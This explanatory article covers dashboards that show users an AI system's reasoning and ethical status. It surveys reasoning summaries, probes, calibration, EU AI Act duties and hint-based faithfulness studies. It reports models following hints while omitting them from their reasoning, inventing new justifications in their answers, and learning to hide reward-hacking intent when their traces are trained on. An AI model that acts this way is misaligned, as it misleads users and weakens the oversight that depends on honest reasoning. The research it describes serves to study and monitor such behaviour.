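# Dashboards that show users an AI system's reasoning and ethical status

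## What is a transparency dashboard for an AI system?

A transparency dashboard is a display beside an AI system's output that gives the user information about the system's reasoning, internal state, reliability or conduct. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks like searching the web or editing files. An ordinary chat window shows little besides the answer. A dashboard is meant to help the user decide how much to rely on that answer.

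Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The right side of the screen shows an encouraging answer. A panel on the left shows a few paragraphs of reasoning that compare the restaurant's likely takings with its rent, followed by the line "Confidence: 85%" and a bar labeled "Sycophancy" that is about a third full. Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

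The user will probably take the paragraphs as an account of how the chatbot arrived at its advice, the percentage as the chance that the advice is sound, and the short bar as a sign that the chatbot is not just flattering them. Any of these conclusions could be wrong while the others are right. The comparison of takings and rent may not have influenced the advice. Answers labelled 85% may be right only 60% of the time. The bar may respond to a polite tone rather than to sycophancy.

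Several chatbots already show some of their reasoning, often as a summary written by a second model. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window with a panel that shows six traits, including sycophancy, and updates at each turn of the conversation.

### The proposal for AI dashboards

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) argues that AI systems need instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, because people use complicated machines more safely when they know what is going on inside. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes the exchange with ChatGPT that led to the idea. Viégas, a Harvard computer scientist and native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and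 addressed her with masculine forms. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine ones. She would not have noticed this in English, because "you" has no gender.

Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg guessed that the network contained a representation of the user, with gender as one of its features, and that the mention of a dress had changed the value. More generally, they conjectured that neural networks learn simplified models of parts of the world, and that designers could display these much as a Tesla's touchscreen displays the cars and lanes around it. There was already some evidence that networks learn such models, since researchers had found a representation of the board inside a language model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Viégas and Wattenberg accepted that it was also plausible that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics. But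 they needed only a weak version of their hypothesis, since a display could be useful even if only a few features were readable.

Viégas and Wattenberg expected two internal models to matter in almost any application. The user model is what the system represents about the person it is talking to, such as their age, their country, or whether they have been rude. Someone who asks for medical or legal advice would want to know that these details are right. The system model is what the system represents about itself. It might include a feature that separates writing fiction from reporting facts, or one that relates to deception. They avoided the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness, which they did not mean to claim.

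A dashboard may show users information that they would not get by asking the chatbot. The essay argued that people learn a great deal from faces and gestures as well as words, and that a system may contain information it "cannot or will not express". The comparison with faces is weak evidence on its own, but later work supports the conclusion. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) cited evidence that language models are highly unreliable at describing how they arrived at their output. Karny and colleagues added that a model may answer according to the user's bias rather than the facts, with no trace of this in the wording of its answer.

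The essay includes a mock-up with simple gauges to the left of a chat window. An orange highlight marks a rapid change, in this case from factual to more fictional writing. The two researchers wanted to show such readings even when they were unstable. On a Tesla's display, cars sometimes jump between lanes while the real cars are stopped at a traffic light, which reminds the driver that the software is fallible. Similarly, a reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" could prompt a user to state their age. The researchers also saw reasons to leave out some readings. A programmer might not enjoy seeing a running estimate of their own skill, and a malicious user could use the gauges to find prompts that push the system towards bad behaviour.

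Viégas and Wattenberg called their whole argument "tentative and untested". In 2023 they had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they cited TalkTuner, a prototype by Chen and colleagues that displays a chatbot's user model, as a sign that the idea was feasible. They took the prototype to a 2025 workshop on AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such systems. Weaver reports that some participants thought certain readings reflected stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces could obscure a complex system.

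The comparison with a car is also limited because a driver who sees a car jump on the screen can check by looking out of the window. A chatbot user has no such check, and cannot tell whether a fluctuating gauge reflects a fluctuating system or a faulty gauge. Whether users should trust a reading therefore depends on how the designers produced it and what they checked it against.

### How a language model produces an answer

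A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the conversation into a long list of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work behind each word at billions of computations. (Anthropic is the company that develops Claude.)

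The model learns these computations during training instead of following rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network when the model makes mistakes, and that this is how the network picks up useful patterns. Because the computations are learned, activations come without labels, and engineers can print out every number and still not know which of them, if any, represent the user's age.

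Many recent systems write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The model produces both the trace and the answer token by token, computing each new token from the text so far, so the trace can influence the answer. But the model's activations also carry information that never appears in the text, so the trace may leave out something that affected the answer.

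### What a panel can contain

A dashboard can show four kinds of information: a record of what happened, text a model wrote, a reading of the model's internal state, and a verdict.

A record comes from the ordinary software around the model and might list the web pages an agent opened or the files it changed. The record is wrong if the software missed an action or gave it the wrong time. More often, users infer too much from an accurate record. For example, a record that the agent opened a page doesn't show that the page affected the answer.

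Reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, and post-hoc explanations (justifications written after the answer) are all text that a model wrote. Such text can be correct about the subject but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers examined a Claude model's internal computations as it added 36 and 59, and found several running in parallel, including one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so a reader checking the explanation would find no error. The researchers' description is also incomplete, because they say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

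A reading of a model's internal state starts from its activations. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as the user's presumed age, from the activations. Another is the trait vector, a direction in activation space along which a trait becomes stronger or weaker. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) found such directions by comparing a model's average activations under instructions to show a trait with those under instructions to show its opposite. A reading can be false because the probe or vector tracks something other than the property it is labelled with. Karny and colleagues warned in 2026 that a display becomes "actively misleading" if it shows low toxicity while the model is behaving toxically.

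The confidence figure in the restaurant example could be text, if the model wrote "85%" as it writes any other words, or a reading, if the software took the figure from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. The two look identical on the screen, and either can be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are, on average, more confident than they are accurate.

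A verdict, such as a green tick beside "Follows safety policy" or a red warning of bias, is a judgement of evidence against a standard. Errors in the evidence can make the verdict wrong. Even with accurate evidence, it can be wrong if the threshold is too lenient or the standard leaves out the behaviour that matters.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish between the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning the computer never used, which may be worse than having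 no explanation.

Users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagined a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each decision, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better choices, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system made its decisions. So an experiment showing that a panel improves people's choices is not evidence that the panel is faithful.

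Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation short enough to read leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg preferred to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks, but even that is hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and model.

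### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, what people say or feel about a system, and reliance is a behaviour, whether they act on its output. Lee and See drew this distinction in *Trust in automation* and collected cases where people had relied on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

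Trust affects how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. A dashboard could lower such students' stated trust in a system without changing how they use it.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 50 of them right, and a user accepts 90 of the answers. If the user cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the results will look roughly like this:

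| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 45 | 45 |
| User rejects | 5 | 5 |

This user has accepted 45 of the 50 wrong answers. Any user who accepts 90 answers must accept at least 40 wrong ones, because only 50 are right. If an on-screen warning reduces the number of accepted answers to 50, the acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but the accepted answers could be the 50 right ones, the 50 wrong ones or any mixture. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, made the same point about research on AI advice. How often people agree with a system does not show whether they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

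Calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Lee and See distinguished three aspects. The overall level of trust should match the machine's abilities (calibration), trust should rise and fall with differences in those abilities (resolution), and it should attach to particular parts or functions of the machine (specificity). Cutting the number of accepted answers from 90 to 50 might correct the overall level of trust without improving resolution. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers largely measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. A paper that reports better calibrated trust may therefore have measured only people's behavior.

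A system has calibrated confidence if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 85 of every 100 answers labeled "85%" are correct. Calibrated confidence can still be of little use to users. For example, a system that is right half the time and labels every answer "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help users tell which answers are correct.

Users can misjudge how likely a model is to be right even when its probabilities are well calibrated, especially if they never see those probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice question. The correct answer is A, but the model chooses C and gives it a probability of 0.46. The model's written explanation does not convey this doubt, and a person who reads only the explanation puts the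 chance that C is right at 0.95.

### Ethical status

On a dashboard, ethical status is information about whether a system's conduct meets stated standards. Examples include the line "No policy violations detected" and a warning that the chatbot is flattering the user. The term does not refer to the AI's moral standing, meaning whether it can suffer or has rights.

A display of ethical status is always a judgment, so it needs a standard as well as a measurement. In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg compared this with driving, where the speedometer shows the car's speed and the law sets the limit. They asked what the equivalent limits for AI systems would be, and suggested that people could hardly agree on any before seeing the readings. In the restaurant example, the sycophancy bar is a third full, but there is no accepted rule for whether that is too much for a chatbot advising someone on their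 savings. If the designers replaced the bar with a green tick, they would be setting that limit themselves, and the user would need to know what it was.

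## What do AI products show of their reasoning today, and what must they show?

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the full reasoning traces of their main models private. Their users see a summary of the reasoning or nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still releases the full trace.

What a user sees also depends on the product. Besides running their own chatbots, these companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send a model a question and receive its answer. A developer who builds a dashboard on an API can show only what the API returns, and may choose to show less. The table gives the terms for developers in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

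| Models | The most a developer can get | Default when the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | A summary | Answer only |
| Anthropic's Claude | A summary | Newer models: answer only. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier: answer and summary |
| Google's Gemini | A summary | Answer only |
| DeepSeek V4 | The full trace | Answer and full trace |

OpenAI wrote its guide for GPT-5.5, but Vercel, whose software connects developers to many companies' models, documents the same kind of summary for GPT-6 Astra. Google's documentation is inconsistent. Its developer pages describe only summaries, while Google Cloud's *사고* (Korean for "thinking"), a page for business customers, says they can inspect the full thinking process in the Agent Studio tool.

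A DeepSeek trace reads like notes. In one of the company's examples, a user asks about the next day's weather in Hangzhou, and the trace includes "I need to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function." DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and read the traces directly.

Users of an open-weight model don't necessarily see its trace, though. OpenAI gives developers the full trace from its open-weight models, gpt-oss, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) it tells them not to show it to end users and recommends a summary instead, as in ChatGPT.

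According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 has been able since October to start answering ChatGPT users while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings later. Subscribers with access to GPT-6 Pro can also follow several agents at work and open finished tasks to see what each agent did, which is closer to a record of actions than to a reasoning trace.

### How full traces gave way to summaries

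In early 2025 users could read much more. DeepSeek's R1 model showed its trace, Anthropic did not use a summarizer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google showed the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers. OpenAI had hidden the traces of its first reasoning models, but in February 2025 it began to show more of what its o3-mini model was doing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* noted that this came in the wake of R1. The new display was still not the trace. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) carried a post by Noam Brown of OpenAI: "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer." (CoT stands for chain of thought.)

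Later that year, Google did the opposite and replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. VentureBeat reported that developers had been using the raw text to find where a model's reasoning went wrong and to adjust their instructions to agents. One wrote that without it they had to "guess" why the model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. He said very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, and that hiding them made the app cleaner. Developers would also be able to get summaries through the API, which had not provided any reasoning before.

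These reasons apply better to the app than to the developers' complaint, and Google partly conceded this. It acknowledged in *Massive Regression*, a thread on its developer forum, that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. Kilpatrick called bringing the raw thoughts back to AI Studio "something we can explore." According to the developer documentation of late 2026, developers still get only summaries.

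Anthropic's change was more gradual. In May 2025, it wrote in the system card for Claude 4, the document that describes the model's testing and behavior, that a smaller model would summarize long thought processes. Only around 5% were long enough for this, so users would see the rest in full. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained a similar statement. Participants in an online discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, noticed that the statement was missing from the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had changed its practice or had just stopped mentioning it.

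Anthropic states in its current API documentation that what a developer sees is "never the raw chain of thought", and no setting returns it. On newer models, the developer has to request even the summary. Anthropic leaves it out by default mainly so that the answer can start to appear sooner. Several recent Claude models may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

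Users can also lose summaries without announcement. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users of the coding agent Codex reported that on July 9, 2026 it began returning empty placeholders instead of summaries. A fix removed the placeholders, but one user still received only headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". When the user sent the same puzzle to the same model through the paid API, it returned whole paragraphs. The user tried only one puzzle, and the two requests used slightly different settings, but the comparison suggests that how much reasoning people see can depend on which of a company's products they use, even with the same model.

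### How a summary is made and what can go wrong

The company's software passes the trace to a second model, which summarizes it for the user. The second model can begin before the first has finished, so the summary often appears in pieces while the user waits. Anthropic says that the summarizer is a different model from the one the developer chose, and that the reasoning model never receives the summary. The summary therefore cannot have influenced the answer, although the trace may have.

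OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary of a model's reasoning. A developer asks for the capital of France, and the model answers in one short sentence. According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint" of Paris's charm, then decided to be direct. The summary sounds like a person thinking, but nothing in it would help a reader check the answer.

Sometimes the summary is missing. Google warns developers that this can happen with simple requests, where the model did not reason enough to produce one. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff explained that o3 sometimes left summaries out, particularly when the request gave it tools to use. Summaries can also be missing after long reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases with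 three versions of the instructions. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, even though the models had spent thousands of tokens on reasoning each time.

When users do get a summary, it leaves out most of the trace. There are few measurements of how much, because outsiders normally can't see the trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary. It also compared 33 summaries of reasoning on math problems (18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol) with their traces, and found flaws consistent with a weaker model having summarized a stronger one's reasoning.

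A flawed summary could seriously mislead the user who asked about the restaurant. If the trace reads "rents there may be around $4,000 a month, but I'm not sure", and the summary reads "Rent is $4,000 a month", the user would see a firm figure where the model had guessed. The comparison covered only 33 summaries, all about math, so it does not show how often a summary would make this error, and it provides little evidence about summaries of financial or medical advice.

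AI companies deliberately omit some reasoning. OpenAI describes a summarizer that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content, and Anthropic withholds some passages for safety reasons. Anthropic's withheld passages arrive as encrypted blocks, so developers can detect them, but users will not know about them unless the developer adds a notice.

The panel may also contain text that was never part of the reasoning. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between the steps of a task, which Anthropic describes as notes for the person watching the agent. If a developer asks for summaries, the updates and the summarized reasoning arrive in the same form, so the developer's software cannot tell them apart. A newer beta setting returns only the updates, which suit a status line better than a panel labeled "Reasoning".

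### Why companies hide the traces

Competitors can use a strong model's traces as examples to train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it, a practice known as distillation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that hiding the traces makes such copying much harder. Anthropic's documentation gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for its summaries but does not specify which misuse. DeepSeek, by contrast, told users of its reasoning model in an earlier version of its documentation that they could "view, display, and distill" the trace.

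Traces are also hard to read. Kambhampati said that most users could not understand them, and that DeepSeek's R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. His "cynical explanation" for why OpenAI hid the traces of its early reasoning models was that people would have noticed how incoherent they were. He expected summaries to be easier to follow but questioned how well they matched what the model had done. As a teacher, he might solve a problem after many false starts and then explain the solution in whatever way helped his students most, without showing them how he had found it.

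A trace can also reveal things a company wants to keep from users. OpenAI's advice on gpt-oss gives two examples, harmful content and a developer's private instructions to the model. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison might still go over some of the steps in its trace. Hiding the private instructions is more debatable, since a user might reasonably want to know that a shop's chatbot is instructed to recommend the shop's own brand.

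*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that hiding traces is more than a technical choice, because it determines whether outside auditors and the people who depend on an AI system can interpret what it does. But auditors and the public don't need the same access. Fear of copying and the risk of harmful content are reasons not to publish every trace, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

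### The pressure to make reasoning presentable

Another argument for hiding traces is that showing them could make them less informative. During training, a model does more of whatever earns a high score. If the score depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly push the model to make its trace look good. But if a company also scores the trace, for example by penalizing passages that would embarrass it in front of customers, the model can learn to leave those passages out, even though the behavior they described may stay the same.

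OpenAI found evidence of this in 2025. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's report that training traces to meet specific criteria, such as containing no thoughts about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), sometimes improved performance in the short run. But this training did not remove all the misbehavior and could teach a model to hide its intent. Less obvious pressure may do similar damage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a penalty for long traces could lead a model to skip important steps.

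The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, applies this argument to public display. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer not to train traces to "look nice", because they can use traces to detect deception and other misbehavior only if the traces stay authentic. It also declines to recommend that companies publish traces, since publication would create pressure to "sanitize" them. The argument may be right, but the Forum's members also have a commercial interest in keeping traces private, which is a reason to ask for evidence that displaying traces leads companies to train them differently. The OpenAI result concerns what happens after a company has decided to score its traces, and is little evidence of whether publication would cause it to do so.

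Companies can avoid this problem by having a separate model summarize the trace for users. A company can make the summary short, polite and safe without training the trace to be any of these things, and its staff can still read the trace for signs of misbehavior. The drawback is that users see a version prepared for them instead of the trace itself.

Even a company that hides its traces can score them by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error in training Claude Mythos had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function, the part of training that assigns scores. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This does not show that the models learned to disguise their reasoning, but a promise not to train on traces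 is reliable only if the company has adequate checks to make sure it is kept.

OpenAI is committed to not applying such pressure directly to its models' reasoning traces. In March 2026 it reported that current reasoning models have little ability to control what they write in these traces, which makes disguised reasoning less of a risk for now. OpenAI did not know why, or whether this would last, and it planned to report the same measure for future models.

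### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains several duties to inform people about AI systems. They differ in who must receive the information and what it must cover.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A chatbot can comply by identifying itself as AI, without explaining any of its answers.

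Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone qualifies for a loan. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organizations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, and any features that help explain its output. Under Article 26, deployers that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people.

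These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems in areas that the Act lists, including employment and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

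Article 86 comes closest to a right to see reasoning. It lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed duties begin.

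None of these provisions requires a company to show a model's reasoning trace, or even a summary of it. A bank that turned down a loan could meet Article 86 by explaining that its system had produced a low score, that missed payments were the main cause, and that an employee had reviewed the result. Handing over a trace might not be enough, because it would not cover the employee's part in the decision. The user who asked a chatbot about investing in a friend's restaurant would have no claim under Article 86, because the chatbot only gave advice and no deployer made a decision about them.

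## Does the written reasoning mention what swayed the answer?

The written reasoning often omits what swayed the answer, though how often varies widely between models. Researchers plant an influence so that they know what a complete trace would include, then check whether the model's trace mentions it. Most of these experiments use models whose full traces outsiders can read.

### How the hint test works

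The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher keeps only these cases and counts how many reasoning traces mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, first without a hint and then with one, and 200 of its answers switch to the hinted option. The researcher sets aside the other 800 because nothing suggests that the hint changed them. If 50 of the 200 remaining traces mention the hint, the rate is 25%. In the other 150, the model justifies its new answer in some other way, perhaps with an argument about the chemistry in the question, even though it chose a different option without the hint.

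Some of the 200 switches may be due to chance, since a model can answer differently on a second try. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a test where the hint gives the correct answer, those 16 would look like switches caused by the hint, and the test would wrongly count their traces as omitting its influence. The error is probably smaller when the hint points to a randomly chosen wrong option, because a model that changes its answer by chance is less likely to land on that one.

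Rates from different studies are comparable only if they count the same cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with the 25% in the example.

### Rates for Claude, DeepSeek and other models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that models would follow a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and then write an explanation that left it out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason before they answer. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned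 it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

How often the reasoning mentioned a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR cites Anthropic's figures of 60% for a hint based on an expert's opinion and 0% for one that imitated an opportunity to cheat the grader. METR also found that such rates were sensitive to details of how the researchers presented the hint. The Anthropic team found that when training led models to exploit hints for a higher score, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

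Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 college-level and graduate-level questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to it in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on what the hint claimed:

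| Type of hint | What the prompt claims | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question's data lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

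The two lowest rates are for social pressure, from an expert or from the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly, which would raise the rates in the last two rows. If the chatbot encourages the user who asked about the restaurant because they sound excited, that influence is closer to the professor's opinion than to the stolen answer key, so the written reasoning is probably less likely to mention it.

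A model's size did not predict its rate. Two models with 32 billion weights each, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model scored higher than the older one. This may be a sign of progress, but two pairs of models are not much evidence. DeepSeek has since moved on to V4, which would have to be tested separately.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the 39% that the Anthropic team had found. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two teams may have used different criteria for what counts as an acknowledgment. Even at the higher rate, about one in four of R1's traces left out a hint that had apparently changed the answer.

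### What the final answer leaves out

Most chatbot users read the answer and little else. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) returns to the same experiment and checks the trace and the answer separately, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace leaves it out** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

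In more than half of the cases, a reader could have learned about the hint from the trace but not from the answer. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Cases where only the answer mentioned the hint were extremely rare. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces mentioned the hint and none of the 819 answers did.

These figures make the answers look more evasive than they were. For the models with the largest gaps, the answer in most cases was just a letter, such as "C". The prompt had asked for one option, so these answers contained no explanation that could have mentioned the hint. Young also detected mentions by searching for keywords, and some of these, such as "source" and "expert", can appear for unrelated reasons. A trace of thousands of words is much more likely to contain one by chance than a short answer is.

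The omission matters more when the answer gives reasons. Young read more than 60 cases and found some in which the model had written a new justification for the hinted option. In one, a medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. In the answer a user would have seen, it instead justified the hinted option by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the trace. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a user would have no reason to suspect from such an answer that the model had followed a hint.

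Users who see a summary fall between these two positions. A summary can mention the hint only if the trace does, and the summarizer may still leave it out. Suppose the trace about the restaurant includes the line "The user seems set on this, so I should be encouraging." If the summary reads "Compared likely takings with rent", it omits the one sentence that would have given the user a reason to discount the advice. Young did not test summaries, so how often this happens is unknown.

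A dashboard could instead tell the model to report anything in the prompt that might influence it. When Mehta explicitly told the models to look for hints, they mentioned them in every trial of the main experiment. But they reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 further trials that contained none, so a dashboard that relied on such reports would often give users false alarms. The instruction also lowered the models' accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning had almost no effect.

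### Who decides what counts as a mention

Ten thousand traces are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a classifier, a program that sorts traces by whether they acknowledge the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases like "the professor suggested" and counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. The second added a vote by three language models on the traces the search had not matched, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and gave 69.7%, the figure in *Lie to Me*.

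The two methods differed by 13 percentage points overall, but by much more for some types of hint. For hints about a professor's opinion, the search with the vote counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging the hint, while Claude counted 53.9%. Claude rejected 883 traces that the first method accepted, and the reverse happened only twice. For hints about the grading system, the two methods differed by only 2.9 points.

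Most of the disputed traces mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. Young's example is a trace that mentions the professor's choice of B, introduces a careful analysis of the chemical properties, and also arrives at B. A phrase search counts this as a mention, but Claude does not, because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

Both readings are reasonable, but the stricter one describes this trace better. The model had picked another option before the professor was mentioned, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. The looser reading is still useful, because a reader who sees the professor's name can at least suspect an influence. Young had no human judgments to compare the classifiers with, so he could not say which was more accurate.

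The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search with the vote and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. A company could advertise its model's traces as 99% faithful based on a real measurement, while a competitor using a stricter classifier could report 68% for the same traces.

### Hints that the model has to work out

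METR replied that the hints in these tests were too easy. A model can process a hint such as "the answer is A" while computing a single token, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR expected traces to be more informative when the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the hint.

To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a colleague explains by email that the target answer is the solution to a riddle plus four. METR checked whether each model could work out a clue when it had to answer immediately. A model that could not would have to work out the clue in its trace.

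METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three where it thought the trace might have left out both the main steps of working out the clue and any mention of using it.

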